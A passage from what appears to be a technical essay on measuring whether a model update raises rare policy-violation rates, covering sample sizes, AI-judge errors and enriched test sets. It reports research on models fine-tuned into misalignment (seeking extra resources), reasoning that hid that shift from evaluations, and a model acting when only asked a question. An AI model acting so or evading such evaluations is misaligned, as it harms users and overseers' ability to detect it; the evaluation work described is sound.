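Suppose each version answers 3,000 prompts, and the old one commits 3 violations and the new one 15. The best estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old is 5. The new version's share of the violations is 15 out of 18, or 83%, with a 95% interval from 58.6% to 96.4%. Converting the ends of that interval to ratios gives 0.586/0.414 = 1.4 and 0.964/0.036 = 27. The two-sided p-value is 0.8%, so the rate has almost certainly risen, but the data are compatible with anything from a 40% increase to a 27-fold one. If the old version had no violations, the interval for the ratio has no upper end. With no violations from the old version and six from the new, the interval starts at 1.2.

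Vaccine researchers use the same conversion, because vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of infection rates. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* uses simulations to compare five confidence intervals built this way. Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guaranteed its coverage in every scenario, but it was consistently wider than the others. The difference was greatest with few cases, and the widths were very similar at 60 total cases.

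Software sometimes pairs a p-value with an interval from a different method, so the two can disagree. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 7 events in 262 trials against 30 in 494. The usual two-sided Fisher p-value is 4.996%, which is just significant at the 5% level. But the odds ratios that the same test fails to reject lie on both sides of 1, with a gap around 1 itself, so a single interval covering them all includes "no change". Fay and Hunsberger recommend *central* intervals, which allow half of the error probability at each end, and a p-value equal to twice the one-sided value. The Clopper-Pearson conversion gives a central interval.

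### How many samples it takes

There are two common formulas for planning a comparison. One uses the difference between the rates and the other the logarithm of their ratio.

With n answers per version and true rates p₀ and p₁, the measured difference has a variance of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n. The square root of this variance is the standard error. A two-sided 5% test calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives the difference formula:

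n = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For a rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000, this is 7.85 × 0.005974 / 0.000016, or about 2,900 answers per version.

The log-ratio formula relies on the fact that the logarithm of a count has a variance of roughly one divided by the expected count. The logarithm of the measured ratio therefore has a variance of about 1/(n p₀) + 1/(n p₁). Requiring ln R to be 2.80 standard errors gives

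n = 2.80² × (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) / (ln R)².

For the same rise, this is 7.85 × 1,200 / 2.59, or about 3,600 answers per version.

Neither approximation is reliable with only three expected violations from the old version, so both are worth checking against the exact probabilities of all possible pairs of counts. Fisher's two-sided test has 78% power with the difference formula's 2,931 answers and 87% with the log-ratio formula's 3,636. It needs about 3,100 answers for 80% power. The mid-p test has 83% power with 2,931 answers, and if both versions violate once per 1,000 answers, it raises a false alarm 3.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Fisher's test.

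A rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 needs far more data. The difference formula gives 23,500 answers per version, and the log-ratio formula gives 24,500. Fisher's test has 78% power at the first size and 79% at the second, and it reaches 80% at just under 25,000. The formulas nearly agree here because the counts are larger. They disagree badly for a tenfold rise, where the log-ratio formula gives about 1,600 answers and the exact requirement is about 1,100.

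*Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) describes the same trade-off. Sample sizes based on the conditional test guarantee the planned power but are larger than necessary, while those based on a normal approximation are smaller but may give slightly less power than planned. The Python library statsmodels includes a power function for the ratio of two Poisson rates that also handles unequal sample sizes and counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

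The following table gives the exact requirements of Fisher's two-sided test at 80% power, rounded to two digits.

| Rate ratio | Expected violations, old and new | Answers per version if the old rate is 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 and 50 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 8.5 and 25 | 8,500 | 85,000 | 850,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 and 15 | 3,100 | 31,000 | 310,000 |
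| 10 | 1.1 and 11 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

The expected number of violations needed to detect a rise depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Detecting a doubling takes about 75 violations in total, and detecting a fivefold rise takes about 18. If the base rate is ten times lower, testers need ten times as many answers to collect that many violations. Smaller rises need even more answers. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 takes about 78,000 answers per version, by the difference formula.

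These numbers are for one answer per prompt. With 20 answers per prompt and a design effect of 5.9, as in *Who Gets Named*, the number of answers needed rises from 3,100 to about 18,000.

### Using what is already known about the old version

A developer has often run the old version for months and knows its rate well, so only the new version needs testing. If the old rate is 1 per 1,000, the developer can test 1,100 new answers and raise an alarm at four or more violations. If the rate is unchanged, the new version would produce 1.1 violations on average and reach four 2.6% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 per 1,000, it would produce 5.5 on average and reach four 80% of the time. This test needs fewer answers partly because it is one-sided, but a one-sided comparison of two new samples would still need about 2,300 answers from each version.

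Collecting more answers can reduce power, because the alarm threshold has to be a whole number. With 810 answers, the developer can raise an alarm at three violations and has 77% power. With 820, an alarm at three would slightly exceed the 5% false alarm limit, so the threshold moves to four and the power drops to 59%. Fay and Hunsberger show that two-sample tests can also lose power as the sample grows. Testers should therefore calculate the exact power at a few nearby sample sizes before choosing one.

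The estimate of the old rate also has to be accurate. Twenty violations in 20,000 answers give an estimate of 1 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.5 per 1,000. If the true old rate is 1.5 per 1,000, the test with 1,100 answers raises a false alarm 8.6% of the time.

The conditional test accounts for this uncertainty when the samples are unequal. With 1,100 answers from each version, a one-sided test detects the rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 only 35% of the time. If the developer has 11,000 answers from the old version and 1,100 from the new one, it detects the rise 74% of the time, close to the 80% possible if the old rate were known exactly. Old answers are useful only if the mix of prompts and the way of judging have stayed the same.

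### Giving both versions the same prompts

If both versions answer the same prompts, testers can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both versions violate, or neither does, give no evidence of a change, so *McNemar's test* (1947) uses only the *discordant* prompts, on which exactly one version violates. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new version violates, and c the number on which only the old one does. If nothing changed, b follows Binomial(b + c, 1/2), so the table of required counts at the start of this section also applies to b and c.

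With many discordant prompts, the test statistic (b − c)/√(b + c) approximately follows a standard normal distribution. When there are few, the choice of method matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a study of 21 children before and after stem cell transplants, in which seven developed overreactive airways and one recovered from them. The two-sided p-value is 7.0% with the exact test, 3.9% with the mid-p test and 3.4% with the normal approximation. Fagerland and colleagues also calculated the false alarm rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, well below the 5% allowed. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The rate of the mid-p test, which they recommend, never exceeded 5%.

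The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two versions' violations coincide. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of prompts as

N = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀) p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on the same prompt. With ρ = 0, this is the difference formula again. When the two rates are similar, pairing reduces the requirement by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ). Kotawala compared five open models on four standard ability tests, 40 comparisons in all, and found that the median saving was a factor of 2.15. Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the correlations on such tests are high.

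Rare violations leave less room for savings. In the running example, ρ cannot exceed 0.45, because the old version violates on at most a fifth of the prompts on which the new one does. The requirement then depends on where the violations come from:

| Source of the violations | ρ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The new version fails on every prompt where the old one fails, and on others | 0.45 | about 1,950 |
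| 1 prompt in 100 is risky; the old version fails on it 10% of the time and the new one 50% | 0.22 | about 2,450 |
| Every prompt carries the same small risk | 0 | about 2,930 |

In the bottom row, whether a prompt produces a violation on a given try is pure chance. The old version's good behaviour on a prompt then doesn't help predict the new version's, so testing both on the same prompts doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. Real models probably lie between the extremes, since Larsen found that many harmful prompts get a refusal on one try and compliance on another. Pairing is still worthwhile because it requires no extra samples and ensures that both versions are tested on the same mix of prompts.

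Pairing also does not remove every dependence between prompts. Kotawala examined two models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect the difference between them. But one model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects, which produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the exam has. An update that makes a chatbot worse only on medical questions would cause the same problem. Testers would then need prompts from many topics, because a thousand medical prompts would largely repeat the same finding.

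### Labelling only the disagreements

Running two versions of a model on thousands of prompts often costs less than having people check the answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the checking for models that choose from a fixed set of outputs, such as a classifier that marks a review as positive or negative. If both versions give the same output for an input, both are right or both are wrong, so that input cannot contribute to the difference in their error rates. That difference therefore cannot exceed the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which the outputs differ.

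Balachandran's method first measures the disagreement rate, which requires no human labels. If that rate is certain to be below the largest rise the developer will tolerate, the update passes immediately. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and the method estimates the difference from those labels. In replayed tests with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When disagreements were too common to skip labelling, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all inputs.

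Balachandran proves that using the disagreements between versions reduces the number of labels needed by a factor proportional to one over the disagreement rate, and that no method can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The reduction is therefore larger when disagreements are rarer. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of inputs and the developer wants to rule out a rise of 4 per 1,000. The proven minimum, at 95% confidence, is about 330 labels for a method that uses the disagreements and about 3,300 for one that ignores them.

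The method is hard to apply to chatbots because Balachandran's guarantees exclude open-ended text that a judge has to assess, and because two versions almost never write the same answer word for word. Nearly every input would therefore count as a disagreement, and the method would save almost no labels. It is better suited to rules about discrete actions, such as whether an agent deletes a file. The tolerance also matters, because an update that raises the violation rate from 1 to 5 per 1,000 adds only 0.4 percentage points, and an audit with a tolerance of 1 point would correctly certify it as safe. A developer who cares about rare violations has to set a much smaller tolerance and collect more labels.

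### Why small tests exaggerate the rises they find

A small test can find a significant rise only if chance has made the rise look larger than it is. With 500 prompts per version, the smallest rise that is significant in a one-sided test is from no violations in the old version to five in the new one, or 10 per 1,000. The true rise in the running example is 4 per 1,000, so every significant result from this test overstates the rise by a factor of at least 2.5, and by a factor of 2.8 on average.

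Such a result is still good evidence that the rate has risen, because the conservative test almost never gives a false positive at this sample size. If one update in ten raised the rate from 1 to 5 per 1,000 and the others didn't change it, about 99% of the significant results would reflect real rises. But a developer who took the measured rise at face value would expect almost three times as many additional violations as users will encounter.

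The exaggeration shrinks as power increases. The test of 1,100 new answers with a known old rate has 80% power. When it signals a rise, the new version's measured rate averages 5.7 per 1,000, compared with a true rate of 5. When counts are large enough for the normal approximation to hold, significant results overstate the true effect by about 40% on average at 50% power and about 13% at 80% power.

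Kotawala reports a borderline result on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions. Two open models differed by 0.46 percentage points, with a p-value of 4.9% by the usual approximation and 5.4% by the exact test. If the true difference were exactly 0.46 points, a repeat of the test would be significant only about half the time. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

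If a small test indicates a rise, a developer who wants to know its size should run both versions on fresh prompts and estimate the ratio from the new answers alone. Including the original answers would carry their exaggeration into the new estimate. The developer should choose the number of fresh prompts based on the smallest rise that would matter, because using the exaggerated rise would make the second test too small as well.

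## When the judge's errors outnumber the violations

The calculations so far assume that the judge (the person or AI model that labels each answer as a violation or not) never makes a mistake. Real judges miss some violations and flag some acceptable answers. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real violations it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable answers it flags.

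Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the old version commits 1 violation per 1,000 answers, the judge will flag this share of its answers:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.0059, or 0.59%.

The judge flags 0.59% of answers, but real violations account for just 0.09 percentage points of that, so only 15% of the flags are correct. The rest are false alarms, because there are 999 acceptable answers for every violation and the judge wrongly flags a small share of them.

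| Per 100,000 answers | Violations flagged | False positives | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 | 500 | 590 | 15% |
| New version, 5 violations per 1,000 | 450 | 498 | 948 | 47% |
| Old version, but the judge's false positive rate is 0.86% | 90 | 859 | 949 | 9% |

A fivefold rise in violations multiplies the number of flags by only 1.6. If the model stays the same but the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.86%, the number of flags increases by the same factor. A developer who sees only the flags can't tell these two situations apart.

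The same judge can look very good in a test where violations are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI safety monitors, reports what share of the monitors' flags would be correct if 8% of cases were harmful, roughly the share of malicious queries in real use. At that rate, 94% of the example judge's flags would be correct. Expecting similar precision when violations are 80 times rarer is the *base-rate fallacy*.

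*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 automated evaluators on its AI product. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false positive rate produced far more false flags than real ones, and more than the human reviewers could handle. For critical cases, the company flags an answer only if every judge on a panel fails it, and stops checking as soon as one judge passes it. If two judges like the one in the example made their mistakes independently, this rule would reduce the false positive rate to 0.0025% and the sensitivity to 81%, and 97% of the flags would be real. The benefit is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

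### Correcting the flagged share

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards from the flags to the violations. Let q be the flagged share, p the violation rate, Se the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Then

q = Se × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (Se − f).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.005895 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

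When violations are rarer than false positives, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the testers estimate the false positive rate at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimated violation rate doubles to 2.1 per 1,000. If they estimate it at 0.6%, the violation rate comes out at −0.1 per 1,000, which is impossible.

Even if the false positive rate is known exactly, the corrected rate can be negative by chance. A test of 500 answers should produce 2.5 false positives on average, so the corrected rate is below zero whenever the judge flags fewer than three answers. With the old version, the corrected rate is negative 43% of the time with 500 answers and about 11% of the time with 10,000.

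Negative estimates also occur in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For film recommendations, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative estimates with zero. Its estimates are negative whenever the flagged share is below the judge's measured false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate comes from 3 errors in 94 cases, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%.

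If the judge flags nothing, the correction can't give a useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found a case like this and argues that the true rate can't be inferred from a judge's 0% without human labels. The labels are used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, and the zero-event bound has to be divided by that share. For 500 answers without a flag, the bound rises from 6.0 to 6.6 per 1,000 if the judge catches 90% of violations, and to 30 per 1,000 if it catches 20%.

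### How many labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected estimate. Suppose the judge labels n answers, and people label a separate calibration set with m₀ acceptable answers and m₁ violations. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se − f)².

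An AI judge can label so many answers that the first term almost vanishes, and the third term is tiny because p² is one in a million. That leaves the second term, which depends on how accurately the testers have measured the false positive rate. To estimate a violation rate of 1 per 1,000 with a standard error of 0.5 per 1,000, people would have to label about 25,000 acceptable answers. If they ignored the judge and labelled randomly chosen answers, they would need about 4,000.

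Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when using the judge is better than using human labels alone. To meet it at a violation rate of 1 per 1,000, a judge that is equally accurate on violations and acceptable answers would have to be right 99.9% of the time. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The condition is easiest to meet when the rate being estimated is near 50%, so these results provide little evidence about rare violations.

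### Adjusting the pass mark

A developer may only want to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper from January 2026, convert a limit α on the violation rate into a limit on the flagged share:

α′ = f + (Se − f) × α.

In the example, a limit of 5 violations per 1,000 corresponds to a flagged share of 0.95%. The test sets its pass mark below that share to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so that an unacceptable model passes only about 5% of the time. The pass mark is lower when there are fewer human labels.

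Suppose the judge labels 100,000 answers, and people have labelled 1,000 acceptable answers and 50 violations to measure its errors. The pass mark is then 0.58%, while the judge flags 0.59% of the old version's answers on average. The old version would therefore pass only about half the time, even though its violation rate is a fifth of the limit. If people instead labelled 1,000 of its answers, chosen at random, and the test allowed at most one violation, it would pass 74% of the time.

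Feng and colleagues simulated a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also used data on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. The method kept wrongful passes near 5%, and with a good judge it passed more acceptable models than human labels alone did. It did much worse than an ideal version with perfectly known error rates, a difference they call the "oracle gap". They warn that the method's normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

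### Limiting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate and the judge's two error rates together. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the three values that best fit both the human labels and the judge's flags. It restricts the error rates to a 75% Bayesian interval calculated from the human labels. This prevents a small calibration set from producing extreme estimates.

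On the toxic comment and unsafe answer data, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that estimates the judge's errors separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

The constraint is much less useful at low violation rates. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 acceptable answers in the calibration set, the 75% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.34% to 0.88%. That interval includes both 0.5% and 0.86%, so the method cannot show whether 948 flags per 100,000 answers come from a worse model or a worse judge. Shen and colleagues also show that if the allowed error rates are wrong, a larger sample does not reduce the resulting bias. At 1 violation per 1,000, a given error in the false positive rate causes 999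 times as much bias as the same error in the sensitivity.

Their variance formulas show that the judge contributes little when people label random answers. Without constraints, even unlimited judge labels reduce the variance by only 14% in the example. They note that two other estimators, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares with the Rogan-Gladen correction, have the same variance in large samples. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, 100 judge labels for every human label would reduce the variance by 93%.

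### Having people check the flags

Human labels are far more useful on answers that the judge flags. Checking every flag removes the false positives, so nobody has to estimate their rate. In 100,000 answers from each version, people would confirm 90 violations by the old version and 450 by the new one. The ratio is again 5, provided that the judge's sensitivity has not changed.

The judge still misses a tenth of the violations, so the developer needs slightly more answers than with a perfect judge. The table shows the numbers for Fisher's two-sided test at 80% power.

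| Change in the violation rate | Answers per version | Flags to check, both versions | Real violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 per 1,000 | 3,400 | 53 | 19 |
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 28,000 | 350 | 75 |
| 1 to 5 per 10,000 | 34,000 | 360 | 19 |
| 1 to 5 per 100,000 | 340,000 | 3,500 | 19 |

In the running example, people have to read 53 answers, compared with about 6,200 without a judge. The judge still saves a lot of reading when violations are rarer, but nearly all of its flags are then false. In the last row, the checkers would read more than 180 answers for every violation they found, and tired checkers may start dismissing real violations.

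Checkers also need a precise definition of what they are counting. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise answers that had adopted a particular false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 flagged answers that had apparently avoided the claim. In 22, the judge had found some other real error, in two the test's label was wrong, and one was unclear. Checkers who confirm every genuine problem will also count violations of other rules, including any that an update has made more common.

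The checkers should not know which version wrote an answer or what the judge decided. In the study of AI recommenders, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls human labels towards that verdict. Mixing some unflagged answers in with the flagged ones makes the verdict harder to guess.

### Looking for missed violations

Checking the flags cannot reveal violations that the judge missed, and some judges miss many. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models respect human rights, compared four AI judges with human labels. Three missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one judge, Fanar, misses outnumbered false positives by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about 5 to 1, so a small change in a judge's instructions can affect its errors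 considerably.

Testers can estimate the number of misses by having people label a random sample of unflagged answers. The full estimate of the violation rate is then

(confirmed flags / all answers) + (unflagged share) × (violations found / unflagged answers checked).

This estimate needs no assumptions about the judge's error rates, but measuring the second part precisely takes a lot of human checking. With the example judge, only about 1 in 10,000 of the old version's unflagged answers is a violation, so people would have to check about 100,000 of them to find ten violations.

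A smaller check can still rule out a serious problem. Suppose the update leads to a new style of violation that the judge hardly recognises, so its sensitivity drops to 20%. A fivefold rise in violations, from 1 to 5 per 1,000 answers, would then raise confirmed violations only from 0.9 to 1 per 1,000. But about 4 in 1,000 unflagged answers would now be violations, and a random check of 750 would find at least one 95% of the time. If a check of 3,000 finds none, the rate of missed violations is below about 1 per 1,000. Sampling borderline answers at a higher rate reduces the number of labels needed, provided that the estimate weights them correctly.

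Testers can also measure the judge's sensitivity by giving it a collection of known violations. MagicSchool keeps a pool of severe failures for this purpose. If the judge flags 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 82% to 95%. This takes much less work than looking for missed violations in a random sample, but the result applies only to violations similar to those in the collection.

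### Kaplan's test of a model against itself

Kaplan measured how much the results of a behavioural test vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The test questions were about other things, such as whether the models would accept more resources than a task needed. The main sets had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another AI model judged the replies.

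In the *null test*, each model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations, about as many as expected by chance.

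Kaplan also had the judge score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to rare violations. Depending on the model and its training, from a few percent to more than half of the answers to Kaplan's self-interest questions were misaligned, so a few wrong labels made little difference. A judge that changes 1.5% of its labels on a second reading changes 15 per 1,000, while the old version in the running example has only 1 violation per 1,000. Scoring the same replies twice also doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes both times.

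The smallest change the test could detect with 80% power was about 3 percentage points for Qwen on the self-interest questions. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the more variable models, and 11 to 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests. The rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 is only 0.4 percentage points. Kaplan calculates that detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each version, far more than the 180 in one of the main question sets. The test is useful for finding broad shifts in a model's tendencies, which may appear before or alongside changes in rare behaviour, but it can't measure rates near 0.1%.

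It also uncovered a large change that the usual settings had hidden. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model's aligned answers to the self-interest questions fell by only 1.2 percentage points with reasoning switched on, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model's fell by 30 points. Measurements of its internal activity also showed a substantial change. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid about four-fifths of the effect.

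With reasoning on, the change became visible only when at least 90% of the training answers were harmful. Kaplan does not know why reasoning has this effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text also seemed to hide part of the change, but the evidence for that is weaker. A developer whose customers can shorten or switch off reasoning should compare the two versions at each reasoning setting, because a rise in violations could be visible in only some of them.

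### Does a constant bias cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be accurate to detect a change. If it makes the same errors before and after an update, those errors should cancel in the comparison. The formula for the flagged share partly supports this. If Se and f stay constant, then

change in flagged share = (Se − f) × change in violation rate.

In the running example, the flagged share rises by 0.358 percentage points, and dividing by 0.895 gives the true rise of 0.4 points. The false positives cancel out of the difference, but they lower the ratio from 5 to 1.6 and still add noise. Detecting the rise from flags alone takes about 9,300 answers per version, compared with 2,900 for a perfect judge by the same formula.

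The argument fails if the judge's error rates depend on which version wrote the answers. An update can change a model's style, length or choice of topics, and any of these may affect how often the judge is wrong. When violations are rare, a very small difference in error rates is enough to distort the comparison. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the old version's acceptable answers and 0.86% of the new version's, the result looks like a fivefold rise in violations.

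The null test compares a model with itself, so the judge sees the same kind of answers both times and its average errors are bound to be equal. Kaplan cites this test as evidence that errors cancel, but it cannot show whether they would cancel between two different versions. Kaplan's own results suggest that they sometimes do not. The judge had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, two marginal differences between models were no longer significant, though the main results held up.

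*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) contains a much larger failure. It tested AI agents with and without memories of earlier tasks and compared an AI judge's labels with reference labels. On 252 cases from one dataset, the judge produced 3 false positives for agents without memory and 58 for agents with it. The published precision and recall imply that the false positive rate rose from about 1% to 29%. The true violation rate roughly doubled, from 10% to 21%, but the share of cases the judge flagged more than quadrupled.

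A judge's errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 22 and 33 points. A method that used separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. These were different models answering exam questions, and two versions of one model are probably more alike. But when violations are rare, much smaller differences in the judge's errors can distort the comparison.

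Fiedler recommends measuring *Youden's J*, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, separately for each model. A large difference suggests that the judge treats the models differently. This check is too coarse for the running example, where the slip in the false positive rate changes J by only 0.004, because Fiedler's 95% intervals for the difference in J were all more than 0.2 wide. It is safer to have people check every flag from both versions, because differences in the false positive rate then become irrelevant. Differences in sensitivity still matter, so unflagged answers from both versions need to be checked too.

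### Anchor items for a judge that changes

The judge can also change between the two tests. Many AI judges run on another company's servers, and the provider may update them without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) detects this with *anchor items*, a fixed set of human-labeled answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

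Li combines the anchors with a second monitor that tracks the judge's scores for new answers. Both use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks the results. If only the monitor for new answers raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchors also raise an alarm, either earlier or within a set waiting period afterwards, it attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a changed judge also distorts the scores for new answers, so the monitor for new answers may raise its alarm first.

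Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers and text summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new items. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the method identified a judge change in all 60 simulated runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, with no alarm in the other ten. The newer judge was more lenient, so it could not have triggered the other monitor, which detects only falling scores.

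A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the scores for new answers. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. The method can mislead when there are too few anchors. In a simulated case with 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

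Li's judges gave graded scores, and their averages shifted by several hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. When violations are rare, smaller changes in the judge matter, and detecting them takes many more anchors. On 200 acceptable answers, a judge with a 0.5% false positive rate makes one mistake on average, and a judge with a 0.86% rate makes 1.7. Even if the changed judge repeated all its old mistakes and only added new ones, a paired test would need about 2,200 acceptable anchors to detect that increase with 80% power. People only have to label the anchors once, but Li notes that the labels can become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes. When the judge and the product change together, Li's method reports only the judge change, so a real rise in violations could be overlooked until someone recalibrates the judge.

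Anchors also cannot show whether an unchanged judge makes more errors on the new version's answers, because the anchors do not include those answers. To compare two versions once, a developer can avoid a changing judge by storing the old version's answers and having the same judge label both sets, mixed together in random order. Anchors are more useful when a developer compares new results with flags from months ago and can no longer run the old judge.

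## Test sets enriched with prompts likely to cause violations

Most prompts in real traffic are harmless, and neither version would break a rule in answering them. An *enriched test set* has a much higher share of prompts that are likely to cause violations, so it produces more violations from fewer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the harassment rules in 17.8% of its answers to a set that OpenAI built around cases its existing models had handled badly. When OpenAI had the model answer a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the estimated rate was 0.056%, about 300 times lower.

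### Changes that an enriched set detects or misses

Suppose 1% of real prompts are risky. The old version violates on 8% of the risky prompts and on 0.02% of the others, so its overall violation rate is

0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.001, or 1 per 1,000.

The table compares the old version with three possible updates.

| | Violation rate on risky prompts | Violation rate on other prompts | Overall rate per 1,000 |
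|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8% | 0.02% | 1.0 |
| Update A | 40% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Update B | 8% | 0.42% | 5.0 |
| Update C | 4% | 0.2% | 2.4 |

Update A is easy to detect with risky prompts alone. For 80% power, the difference formula requires about 25 risky prompts per version, and Fisher's two-sided test requires just over 30. With ordinary traffic, Fisher's test requires about 3,100 prompts per version because only about 31 of them are risky. The enriched set includes only the risky prompts.

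Update B raises the overall rate just as much, but the enriched set shows no change, however large the set is. To detect update B, testers would need about 2,200 of the other prompts per version. The enriched set is even more misleading for update C, because violations on the set halve while the overall rate more than doubles.

Updates can make a model worse on ordinary requests, which a test set of dangerous requests would not reveal. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo internal coding tasks, it found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to take action when the user had only asked a question.

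### Where the risky prompts come from

The simplest source of these prompts is past failures, but developers can only collect the failures that somebody noticed. To test for factual errors, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Users are less likely to report a violation they wanted, such as instructions for making a weapon. If an AI judge looks for failures, people should check the conversations it flags before adding the prompts to the test set, because most of the flags can be false when violations are rare.

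Adversarial prompts, which people or programs write to make a model fail, reveal weaknesses that attackers think of but are less useful for finding violations that ordinary users run into by accident. These prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary use, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could confirm this.

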